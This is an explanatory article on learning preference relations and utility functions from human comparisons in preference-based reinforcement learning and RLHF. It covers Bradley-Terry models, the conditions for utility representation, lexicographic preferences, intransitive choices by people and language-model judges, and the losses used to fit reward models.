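# Learning preference relations and utility functions from human comparisons to optimise a policy

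## What can be learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from feedback on its behaviour. In the standard version, the feedback is a number called the reward, and the program learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead judges which of two behaviours is better, and the program learns how to act from many such judgements. Companies that build chatbots train them in much the same way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the switch from numerical reward labels to comparisons as central to RLHF.

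Two kinds of model can be learned from comparisons. One takes a pair of options and predicts which a person would prefer. The other gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. The difference is minor when judgements are consistent, but it matters when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or when they decline to choose.

### States, actions and a missing reward

Most work in the field describes the task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule δ(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be its position and the location of the dirt, and the actions its possible movements. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁,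 a₁, …, sₙ). The policy and the transitions can both be random, so one policy can produce many trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of every action and transition that followed.

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward function r(s, a) and looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually counting later rewards for somewhat less. Sometimes the problem supplies a natural reward. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, mention the waiting time of passengers in lift control and the distance covered by a robot that is learning to walk. In other problems the designers have to make up a number, as in their example of a medical treatment problem where the death of the patient was set at −60. An infinitely bad reward would express the idea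 that the doctor should avoid a death above all else, but Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that infinite values break the standard algorithms, so the designers have to choose an arbitrary finite value. That value then determines how much of every other benefit is worth one death, presumably without anyone having meant to decide this.

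A decision process without a reward function gives no basis for ranking one outcome above another. Wirth and colleagues replace the reward function with the probability ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) that the human prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂ when asked to compare them. The learner cannot observe ρ directly. It has only a finite list of judgements drawn from ρ, some of which will contradict others because people make mistakes.

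A language model's answer to a prompt is a trajectory with one step, where the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses this framing, which the literature calls a contextual bandit because the model makes one choice in a given situation and no later situation depends on it. Each word of the response could also count as a separate action, but people judge whole responses, so the one-step view fits the data better. It also fits conversations if the state is the conversation so far. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two candidate responses at each turn, and a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

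### What one comparison records

A comparison is one human judgement that one option is better than another. The options may be actions, trajectories or written responses, and the choice affects how hard the task is for the human and for the learner. If the human compares two actions in the same state, the learner only has to pick the preferred action in each state, but the human has to foresee each action's long-term consequences. Two complete trajectories are far easier for the human to judge because their outcomes are visible, but the learner has to work out which actions made one trajectory better. Wirth and colleagues call trajectory comparisons the most general form, since a comparison of two actions is formally a comparison of two one-step trajectories. They also report that no algorithm known to them could handle trajectories with different starting states. For example, a chess player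 may prefer one game to another because White began it a rook ahead, and that preference is not evidence about the moves.

The notation builds on a single relation. Write A ⪰ B for "A is at least as good as B". Fürnkranz and colleagues derive three cases from it:

- A ≻ B (strict preference): A ⪰ B holds and B ⪰ A does not.
- A ∼ B (indifference): both hold.
- A ⊥ B (incomparability): neither holds.

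A human with no favourite between two options may be indifferent or may be unable to compare them, and a small improvement to one option can show which. Someone indifferent between two cups of tea will prefer whichever one comes with a biscuit, but someone who cannot compare a longer life with a less painful one may still be unable to choose after one of them is slightly improved. Fürnkranz and colleagues expect incomparability wherever the learner pursues several goals, since one trajectory can be better for one goal and worse for another.

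In practice, researchers do not always separate equal options from incomparable ones. Wirth and colleagues write A ∼ B whenever neither option is strictly preferred, which includes both cases. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the label 0.5 for two trajectories that are equal, while *SENIOR* (2025), which presents a method for choosing the pairs to show the human, uses (0.5, 0.5) for two that are "incomparable". In training, both labels pull the two options' estimated utilities together, so the learner ends up treating them as equally good whatever the human meant. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a response, and avoided the issue by dropping every comparison at the weakest setting.

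Because judgements vary, a probability, P(A ≻ B), is often more useful than a definite verdict. If the human must choose, P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ A) add up to 1. The meaning of the probability depends on who is asked. Wirth and colleagues consider one expert who sometimes errs, so 0.7 means the expert picks A seven times in ten. Munos and colleagues suggest treating it as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers A. In that case, 0.7 can mean that seven people in ten firmly prefer A and three just as firmly prefer B, although the data look the same as those from the single expert.

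### The feedback and the model are separate choices

A learner can build either a preference relation or a utility function from either comparisons or ratings, although people tend to assume that comparisons go with relations and ratings with utility functions. In their *ECAI 2012 Tutorial on Preference Learning*, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier list the type of training input and the type of preference model as different dimensions of a problem, and examples exist for every combination.

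| | The learner builds a preference relation | The learner builds a utility function |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback is a comparison** | Cohen, Schapire and Singer train a predicate that takes two items and predicts which should rank higher | Tesauro trains a network on pairs of game positions and ends up with a score for single positions |
| **Feedback is a number for one option** | Fürnkranz and colleagues turn numerical outcomes into comparisons of actions and learn to rank the actions | A recommender system learns from product ratings to predict the ratings a customer has not yet given |

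Tesauro's method, which he named comparison training, learns to assign numbers to positions from comparisons that contain no numbers. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier describe the network in *Preference Learning* as having two identical halves. Each half receives one of the two positions, and the training signal indicates which is preferable. After training, either half can be used alone to assign a number to a single position. These numbers are a by-product of making the network compare positions by evaluating each one separately.

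In the cell for numbers in and a relation out, the numbers in the experiments of Fürnkranz and colleagues were outcomes observed for trajectories, not human ratings. Ratings would be handled the same way, by ordering two options by their numbers and then discarding the numbers. Ratings can always be converted into comparisons, but Wirth and colleagues note that pairwise preferences alone are not enough to recover a grading. In chess, for example, commentators mark a position ± when White has the upper hand and += when White is merely better. White should prefer ±, but one can't tell from the symbols how many more games White will win. The information is ordinal (it gives the order) and not cardinal (it does not give the relative size of the differences).

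Some methods go through both stages. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collects running numerical scores from people as they watch a policy at work, converts the scores into ordinal comparisons, and then fits a utility function to the comparisons.

Ratings contain more information than comparisons, but the usual reason for collecting comparisons is that they are easier to make. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that such feedback is more natural and less difficult to acquire in many applications. This is plausible, but people may not agree with one another more when they compare than when they rate. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), citing work by Kreutzer and colleagues, reports that preference-based feedback did not improve agreement between annotators over ratings. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

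### Three learning targets

Wirth and colleagues sort the literature by what the learner produces from a list of comparisons: a policy directly, a model of the human's preference relation, or a utility function. Every method must eventually deliver a policy, so the preference model and the utility function are intermediate steps.

Direct policy learning searches for a policy that fits the comparisons, without first learning a separate model of the human's preferences. A 2012 method by Wilson and colleagues keeps a probability distribution over policies and favours those whose trajectories are closer to the ones the human preferred than to the ones the human rejected. It therefore needs a measure of distance between trajectories, and for many tasks nobody knows a sensible one. Among methods for language models, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also skips the separate model and adjusts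 the policy directly on the comparisons. It is a less clear case of direct policy learning, though, because Munos and colleagues describe its training objective as defined through a Bradley-Terry utility function.

A pairwise preference model takes two options, say actions a and a′ in state s, and predicts which one the human would prefer, or with what probability. Training it is an ordinary classification problem, with the human's choices as the labels. A further step has to turn the predictions into a policy, for instance by counting them as votes. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier find this approach appealing because the learner uses each comparison directly, without translating it into a constraint on hidden utility values. However, training does not ensure that the predictions are transitive. The model may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case no single ranking fits all three predictions.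 Pairwise models can also require more computation. Comparing ten responses takes ten evaluations with a utility function, but 45 with a pairwise model if every pair is evaluated.

A utility function also stands in for the human, but it scores one option at a time. Wirth and colleagues write U(τ) for the utility of a trajectory and often break it down into a sum of utilities for its steps, U(s, a). This reduces the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning, with U in place of the missing reward. They call U a utility rather than a reward because the estimate can change as new comparisons arrive, whereas a reward function is fixed. U doesn't have to match what the human actually has in mind, as long as the best policy according to U is also the best according to the human. Standard RLHF takes this approach. The developer collects comparisons, fits a utility function (the reward model), and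 then optimises the language model against it, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model (the reference policy).

This last route is the most common. According to *OPRIDE* (2026), most earlier work on preference-based reinforcement learning uses the Bradley-Terry assumption with an underlying reward function. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024), a review of the field, concentrates on direct policy learning and utility functions and gives pairwise preference models little more than a sentence. In the same year, Munos and colleagues tried to revive pairwise preference models for use with language models.

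### Where the distinction came from, and some confusing names

The distinction between preference relations and utility functions is older than machine learning. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier took it in 2010 from the theory of choice and decision, where both were established ways of modelling preferences, and observed that each gives rise to its own learning problem. Two years later, they and their colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning. They argued that existing methods learned either too much or too little. Some learned a precise value for every action, when the order of the actions is enough to choose the best one. Others learned only the best action, which does not indicate which alternative to explore next. Learning a ranking of the actions is a middle option between these two.

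*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2013) divides approaches into relational ones, which define a preference relation between policies without giving any policy a value, and value-based ones, which attach a number to each policy. The 2017 survey instead classifies methods by what the learner builds from the comparisons, so the two classifications do not always match. For example, the 2012 algorithm of Fürnkranz and colleagues is value-based in the 2013 paper but preference-model learning in the 2017 survey. Sources classify an early method by Akrour and colleagues in three ways. The 2017 survey lists it among the methods that fit utility functions, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites it as direct policy learning, and Munos and colleagues say that it learned a preference model.

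The most confusing term is "preference model", which has two meanings. For Munos and colleagues, a preference model takes two responses and returns the probability that a person prefers one to the other. For Bai and colleagues, it takes a single response and returns a score, which then serves as the reward in training. *WorldPM* (2025) likewise states that reward modelling "is also known as preference modeling". The two kinds can be distinguished by their inputs. A model that scores one option at a time is a utility function, even if it is called a preference model, while a model that needs both options is a pairwise preference model. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) calls the one-option kind "pointwise".

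### Two tables of preferences

The rest of the discussion uses an example with three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt. Each entry in the tables gives the probability that a person prefers the row response to the column response.

**Table 1: consistent preferences**

| | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| **B** | 0.27 | – | 0.73 |
| **C** | 0.12 | 0.27 | – |

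Three numbers generate the whole of Table 1. Give A a utility of 2, B a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, and apply the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their utilities:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

This probability is the logistic function of the difference in scores. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 (A against B, and B against C), and a difference of 2 gives 0.88 (A against C). Bai and colleagues used the same formula to check their scores against human choices. If two responses differ by 1 in score, people should prefer the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. For a model trained on the helpfulness data alone, the predicted rates matched people's choices very well.

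**Table 2: cyclic preferences**

| | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **B** | 0.3 | – | 0.8 |
| **C** | 0.6 | 0.2 | – |

In Table 2, most judgements favour A over B, most favour B over C, and most favour C over A. A pairwise preference model can represent this cycle as three probabilities. No utility function can reproduce it under the Bradley-Terry model, because that would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

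The cycle depends on the entry of 0.6. If people preferred C to A only 40% of the time, A, B, C would be a consistent order. The tables give exact probabilities, but a learner has only samples, and a six to four split in ten comparisons of C with A is weak evidence of a preference. If the true rate is 0.6, it takes around a hundred comparisons for the observed rate to typically lie two standard errors from an even split, so a cycle in a small data set may well be noise.

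## When a preference relation can be expressed as a utility function

The preferences in Table 2 form a cycle, so they have no Bradley-Terry utility function. A relation without a cycle may not have one either. Whether it has another kind of utility function depends on what the numbers assigned to the options must do. They may only need to put the options in the right order. If outcomes are uncertain, they must also rank gambles over the options. In the Bradley-Terry model, they must instead predict how often a person picks one option over another.

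| What the numbers have to reproduce | What the preferences have to satisfy | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the options | Completeness and transitivity, on a finite set | Everything except the order |
| The order of gambles over the options | Completeness and transitivity over gambles, continuity, independence | The zero point and the unit |
| The probability of each choice | The odds multiply to 1 around every cycle | The zero point |

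### Getting the order right

A preference relation is complete when every two options satisfy A ⪰ B or B ⪰ A (or both), so no pair is incomparable. If a complete relation on a finite set is also transitive, it has a utility function. One such function scores each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If A ≻ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as. A's score also includes A itself, which B's score does not, so A's score is higher. If A ∼ B, the scores are equal. For three options ranked A ≻ B ≻ C, the scores are 3, 2 and 1.

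Only the order of these scores matters. Utilities of (2, 1, 0), (2, 1.9, 0) and (1000, 3, −7) for A, B and C all represent the same relation, as does any increasing transformation of them.

A complete preference relation must also be transitive to be expressed as a utility function. Wirth and colleagues write in their survey that a scalar utility function "always exists provided that there are no incomparable trajectory pairs". The majority judgements in Table 2 are a counterexample, because every pair has a winner but no three numbers can represent the preferences. The survey cites von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem assumes transitivity, so Wirth and colleagues presumably take it for granted. This gap is easy to overlook in practice because an interface that forces people to choose a winner in every pair makes the data complete but not necessarily transitive.

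### Ranking gambles

If the learner could choose its outcome with certainty, the order of the outcomes would be enough, because it would just take the best one. But in most decision processes chance affects what happens, so a policy produces a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe ordinary reinforcement learning as comparing these lotteries by first turning every trajectory into a number and then replacing each lottery with its average. This average depends on the size of the numbers as well as their order.

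Suppose one policy always leads to B, while another leads to A half the time and to C half the time. If the utilities of A, B and C are (2, 1, 0), both policies have an expected utility of 1, so they are equally good. If the utilities are (2, 1.9, 0), the first policy is better, because B is worth 1.9 and the gamble is still worth 1. If they are (2, 0.1, 0), the second policy is better. All three sets of utilities rank A above B and B above C, so a learner can't determine which policy the human would want from comparisons between these outcomes, however many it collects.

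John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions in 1944 that fix the sizes of the gaps. The person has to compare lotteries as well as single outcomes. These comparisons must be complete and transitive, and they must also satisfy two further conditions:

- **Continuity:** if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is a probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which the person is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
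- **Independence:** if the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a lottery between A and C to the same lottery with B in the place of A, whatever C is and however likely it is (short of certain).

Someone who satisfies all four conditions ranks lotteries by their expected utility, for some utility function over the outcomes. Continuity gives a way to measure this function. If u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If p is 0.5, the utilities have the same spacing as (2, 1, 0), and if p is 0.95, they have the same spacing as (2, 1.9, 0). The values 1 and 0 are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change how the lotteries are ranked. The relative sizes of the differences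 between utilities are fixed, which makes this information cardinal.

People who compare two finished trajectories or two written responses never reveal p, because neither option is a lottery. Most methods instead get their cardinal information from the inconsistency of people's answers.

### Predicting how often people choose each option

The Bradley-Terry model turns that inconsistency into utility differences, but not every set of probabilities fits it. A short calculation shows which do. Dividing P(A ≻ B) by P(B ≻ A) gives the odds of A over B. In the Bradley-Terry model they equal

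P(A ≻ B) / P(B ≻ A) = exp(u(A) − u(B))

If the odds of A over B are exp(u(A) − u(B)), and likewise for every other pair, then the odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A multiply to 1, because the exponents add up to 0. The same holds for any longer cycle. Conversely, if the odds multiply to 1 around every cycle and no probability is exactly 0 or 1, some utility function reproduces all the probabilities. One such function gives C a utility of 0 and every other option a utility equal to the logarithm of its odds of being preferred to C.

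**Table 3: the odds test**

| | Odds of A over B | Odds of B over C | Odds of C over A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | 0.73 / 0.27 = 2.7 | 0.73 / 0.27 = 2.7 | 0.12 / 0.88 = 0.14 | 1 (up to rounding) |
| Table 2 | 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 14 |
| A over B 0.9, B over C 0.9, A over C 0.6 | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 | 54 |

The preferences in the last row are transitive. Most judgements favour A over B, B over C, and A over C, so the utilities (2, 1, 0) give the right order. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two odds imply that A beats C with odds of 81 to 1, or about 99% of the time, and the actual figure is 60%. The product is even further from 1 than in Table 2, which contains a cycle. The test therefore measures how far the probabilities are from the Bradley-Terry model, and probabilities can fail it badly without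 a cycle. A learner that uses this model can get the ranking wrong as well as the probabilities, even when the true preferences are transitive, as Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, citing earlier work by Bertrand and colleagues.

The test needs a lot of data. Suppose the true probabilities are those of Table 1 and people compare each pair ten times. If the splits are 7–3 for A over B, 7–3 for B over C and 9–1 for A over C, the product is 0.6. Changing one judgement, so that the last split is 8–2, raises the product to 1.4. A split of 10–0 makes the odds infinite.

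When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the choice probabilities determine the utilities up to a constant added to all of them. The scale is fixed because a utility difference of 1 always means a 73% chance of preferring the option with higher utility. Some versions multiply the difference by a parameter for how consistent the person is. The probabilities then no longer determine the scale, because large differences judged erratically can give the same data as small differences judged consistently.

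Neither theorem guarantees that these utilities agree with the ones that von Neumann and Morgenstern defined. Someone who picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, can have Bradley-Terry utilities of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. An even chance of A or C then has the same average utility as B, but the person may strongly prefer getting B for certain. Comparisons of single responses only provide evidence about how often people choose one option over another, not about what risks they would take to get it.

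### Outcomes that nobody can rank

Incomparable outcomes violate completeness. Fürnkranz and colleagues built an example from a simulation of chemotherapy, in which a higher dose shrinks the tumour and makes the patient sicker. They compared two courses of treatment with the following rules:

- If the patient survives only one of the treatments, that treatment is better.
- If the patient dies under both, the treatments are incomparable.
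- If the patient survives both, one treatment is at least as good as the other when its highest toxicity over six months is no greater and the tumour at the end is no larger.

The last rule leaves many pairs unranked. Take three treatments that the patient survives: X has toxicity 2 and tumour size 1, Y has toxicity 1 and tumour size 3, and Z has toxicity 3 and tumour size 2. X is better than Z on both counts. Y is less toxic than X and Z but leaves a larger tumour, so it is incomparable to both.

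Treating incomparable options as equally good, as the 0.5 labels in some datasets do, makes the relation complete but no longer transitive. Then X ∼ Y and Y ∼ Z, so a utility function would have to give all three treatments the same number, although X is better than Z.

A weaker kind of utility function does exist. It gives the better option a higher number whenever the human has a strict preference, but it also ranks the pairs that the human left open. For example, adding toxicity and tumour size and reversing the sign gives −3 for X, −4 for Y and −5 for Z, so X ranks first. If toxicity counts three times as much, the numbers are −7, −6 and −11, and Y ranks first. Both versions agree with the human's only strict preference, X over Z. The treatment the patient gets therefore depends on the weights, and the comparisons provide no reason for choosing one set over the other.

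The alternative is to keep several utility functions and call an option better only when they agree. Here two functions, one for toxicity and one for tumour size, together represent the relation exactly. The learner then has no single number to maximise.

### Avoiding death at any cost

The first chemotherapy rule gives survival priority over everything else. This kind of order is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are equal.

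A utility function can represent the priority on avoiding death if there are only a few possible outcomes and they are certain. Survival with a small tumour can get a utility of 2, survival with a large tumour 1, and death 0. But when treatments carry risks, avoiding death "at any cost" violates continuity. A doctor who means it literally would never accept a lottery between survival with a small tumour and death in place of certain survival with a large tumour, however close to 1 the probability of survival in the lottery.

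With any finite penalty for death, a learner that maximises expected reward accepts such a lottery if the risk of death is small enough. Take the reward of −60 for death that Fürnkranz and colleagues criticise, and suppose that survival is worth 0 with a large tumour and 3 with a small one (the 3 is made up for this example). A treatment that shrinks the tumour but kills the patient with probability q has an expected reward of 3(1 − q) − 60q. This is positive whenever q is below 3/63, so the learner accepts a risk of death of up to about 4.8%. A penalty of 6,000 lowers the limit to 0.05%.

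A lexicographic order on continuous measurements doesn't even have an ordinal utility function. Suppose that a function r represented the order on pairs (x, y), where x has priority. For every x, r(x, 1) would be greater than r(x, 0), so there would be a rational number between them. The gap for a larger x would lie entirely above the gap for a smaller one, so each x would need a different rational number. This is impossible because there are more real numbers than rational numbers. The argument does not apply to the finite set of numbers that a computer can store, but on that set r would have to increase by enormous steps between neighbouring values of x.

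Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, respond by learning an ordered list of utility functions r₁, r₂, …, rₖ from comparisons. Their method, LORI, also has to deal with a practical weakness of lexicographic orders. Two treatments almost never score exactly the same on the first criterion, so a strict rule would hardly ever reach the second. LORI therefore learns a threshold ε for each function and models a choice between A and B as follows:

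1. Compare A and B on r₁. If one is better by more than ε₁, it will probably win.
2. If neither is better by that much, compare them on r₂ with the threshold ε₂.
3. Continue down the list. If no function separates them, the model predicts no preference.

The probability that A is significantly better than B on function i is

P(A ≻ᵢ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − εᵢ)))

where αᵢ describes how consistent the person is. With one function, a threshold of 0 and α = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The learner adjusts the functions and thresholds by gradient descent until they make the observed comparisons as probable as possible, and in doing so it also finds out which criterion has priority.

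The first test used simulated cancer patients and simulated experts. The experts' first priority was to keep the average white blood cell count above a limit, and their second was to keep the tumour small. LORI predicted 92.4% of 1,000 new comparisons correctly, compared with 89.1% for T-REX, which fits a single utility function to the comparisons. The gain was small, with an error of ±2.7 points over five repetitions. The test also favoured LORI, because Hüyük and colleagues generated the experts' answers from LORI's own model.

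The second test used American liver transplants from 2019. The researchers treated each transplant as a preference for the recipient over everyone else on the waiting list, which gave them about 2.45 million comparisons. They described each patient by need (how soon they would die without a transplant) and benefit (how many days a transplant would add). T-REX found a constant exchange rate, with about 1.6 days of benefit outweighing one day of need. LORI put need first, so when two patients differed in need by more than about 65 days, no benefit was large enough to change the decision. This fits the American system, which offers organs according to how sick patients are, with doctors then considering the benefit when they decide whether to accept. But both methods could only use linear functions of need and benefit, so the test does not rule out that a single curved utility function would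 have done as well.

The thresholds can also produce cycles. Hüyük and colleagues give an example with two criteria, both with a threshold of 1, and three options: A = (−0.6, 2), B = (0, 0) and C = (0.6, −2). A and B differ by only 0.6 on the first criterion, so the second decides and A wins. B beats C in the same way. But C is ahead of A by 1.2 on the first criterion, which is more than the threshold, so C beats A. (They state that each of these preferences has a probability above one half. With their setting of α = 1, the formula gives only 0.48 for the first two, but the opposite choices are less likely, at 0.42, so the cycle remains.) A person with clear priorities who ignores small differences can therefore have cyclic preferences without making any mistakes.

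### Cycles in one person's choices

Amos Tversky tested this mechanism on people in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, where a difference of 1/24 is hard to see. He therefore expected people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and so on. But he expected them to prefer the last gamble to the first, because the difference in chances between those two is obvious.

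Eight students made each choice twenty times, and most showed the predicted cycle. Tversky had selected them from eighteen volunteers because their choices in a preliminary session had tended towards this cycle. His experiment is good evidence that some people have cyclic majorities, but we can't use it to estimate how common they are.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that when the majority of a person's choices between each pair of options form a cycle, this doesn't show that the person ever had cyclic preferences. They may have a transitive ranking at every moment but switch rankings from day to day. If they hold the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each, they will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

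This explanation can be tested. Under any ranking of three options, one or two of the statements A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A are true. So if a person only switches between rankings, the three probabilities must add up to between 1 and 2. In the example they add up to exactly 2. In Table 2 they add up to 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce that table. Regenwetter and his co-authors found that such mixtures fitted the choices of nearly all the people they examined, which makes Tversky's result much weaker evidence of cyclic preferences than it first appears. Still, no single utility function describes all the choices of someone who switches between rankings, and one fitted to the pooled data will be wrong about at least one of the three majorities.

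Carlos Alós-Ferrer and co-authors returned to the problem in 2022, also using data on how long people take to decide. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, so response times help separate real preferences from errors. They concluded that noise could not explain a sizeable share of the cycles. Pásztor and colleagues cite their work as evidence that human preferences contain cycles.

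### Cycles in comparisons of language-model responses

Choices between monetary gambles may be a poor guide to choices between written answers, but the available measurements for written answers mostly concern language models acting as judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses and judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. The researchers found that "slightly better" answers were especially unstable, and kept only "much better" answers for testing their models.

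Such instability produces cycles even in people whose underlying preferences are consistent. Suppose a person has a fixed ranking of three responses and each judgement agrees with it 80% of the time. Two judgements of the same pair then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the rate the study observed. If they judge each of the three pairs once, the chance of a cycle is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A person who chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. So cycles in around 16% of triples, when one person judges each pair once, are no evidence against a utility function.

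The rates for model judges are mostly lower than this. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three language models choose between long answers to questions, taking the majority of three attempts at each comparison. GPT-4o's choices formed cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. Random error probably explains less here than it does in people, because the researchers set the models to vary as little as possible and used majorities. Sensitivity to irrelevant features may explain more. Swapping the order of the two answers lowered the accuracy of Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 by almost two percentage points but hardly affected GPT-4o.

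The rate also depends on how the model is asked. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports a rate of only 2% for GPT-4o when it graded pairs on a five-point scale and the researchers averaged over its possible answers. When models ranked pairs, writing out their reasoning first made them more accurate but also led to more cycles.

Many of the cycles seem to involve options that are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) attributes some of them to indecision on close pairs, and finds that larger models in the same family generally produce fewer cycles. It also finds that the number of cycles is a poor guide to a judge's quality. The small model Gemma-3-4B had far more cycles than GPT-5.4-nano, but its rankings did not agree significantly less with human rankings. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also finds more violations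 when the compared systems perform about equally well, and very few cycles once it averages the judgements over many prompts.

Researchers have also begun to ask whether a model's cycles could come from switching between consistent rankings, as Regenwetter and his co-authors proposed for people. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) offered gambles to several versions of Llama and tested two hypotheses, that the majority choices are transitive and that the choices come from a mixture of transitive rankings. Only versions trained for chat or following instructions showed violations, and only Llama 3 8B Instruct violated both hypotheses. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) favours the mixture hypothesis. If that is right, a single model's answers can resemble those of a group of people who each have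 consistent preferences but disagree with one another.

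## Fitting a utility function to comparisons

Some judgements contradict each other, so no utility function can fit all of them. The usual method is to choose the utilities that make the observed judgements most probable.

### The Bradley-Terry likelihood

Write σ for the logistic function, so that the Bradley-Terry probability of A over B is σ(u(A) − u(B)). If the judgements are independent of each other, the probability of the whole list is the product of the probabilities of the single judgements. This product is the likelihood of the utilities:

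likelihood(u) = σ(u(winner₁) − u(loser₁)) × σ(u(winner₂) − u(loser₂)) × …

Multiplying thousands of numbers below 1 gives a result too small for a computer to store accurately. Programs therefore take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse the sign. The result is a loss, which the learner tries to make as small as possible:

loss(u) = −Σ log σ(u(winner) − u(loser))

A judgement adds 0.69 to the loss if the two options have equal utilities, 0.13 if the preferred option's utility is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2.

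The learner reduces the loss by gradient descent, changing the utilities in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If d is the winner's utility minus the loser's, the derivative of −log σ(d) is −(1 − σ(d)). Each step therefore raises the winner's utility and lowers the loser's by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(d), the probability that the model gave to the opposite judgement. This probability is 0.5 when d is 0 and 0.12 when d is 2. It rises to 0.88 when d is −2, where the model gave the loser the higher utility.

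For example, suppose A and B both start at 0 and the step size is 0.1. One judgement in favour of A moves A to 0.05 and B to −0.05. If A had started at 2 and B at 0, the same judgement would have moved them only to 2.012 and −0.012, because the model already gave it a high probability.

The step changes the neural network's weights so that the winner's score goes up and the loser's goes down. Because the network computes every score from the same weights instead of storing a separate number for each response, the scores of similar responses change too. This is how the network can score responses that nobody has compared.

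### Contradictory judgements

Suppose people compare A with B ten times, and seven of the judgements favour A. Each of those seven raises the utility difference, A's utility minus B's, by 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability that A is preferred to B. Each of the other three lowers it by p. These changes cancel when 7(1 − p) = 3p, which gives p = 0.7 and a utility difference of about 0.85. If all ten judgements favoured A, none would lower the difference, and it would grow without limit, but more and more slowly. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore needs some contradictory judgements, or a penalty on large values, to give finite utilities.

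Several early methods used ranking support vector machines, which replace the logarithmic loss with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − d). The push is 1 as long as the winner leads by less than 1, and 0 after that. With a 7–3 split, seven pushes up outweigh three pushes down until the difference reaches 1, where the seven stop. A 6–4 split and a 9–1 split also give a difference of 1. The hinge loss thus preserves which option won the majority but not by how much. (Support vector machines usually also penalise large weights, which can make the difference smaller.)

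Wirth and colleagues also describe a method by Jain and colleagues in which the push is always the same size. This is equivalent to minimising the loss −d. With a 7–3 split, the four surplus judgements keep increasing the difference at a constant rate, so the result depends on when the program stops.

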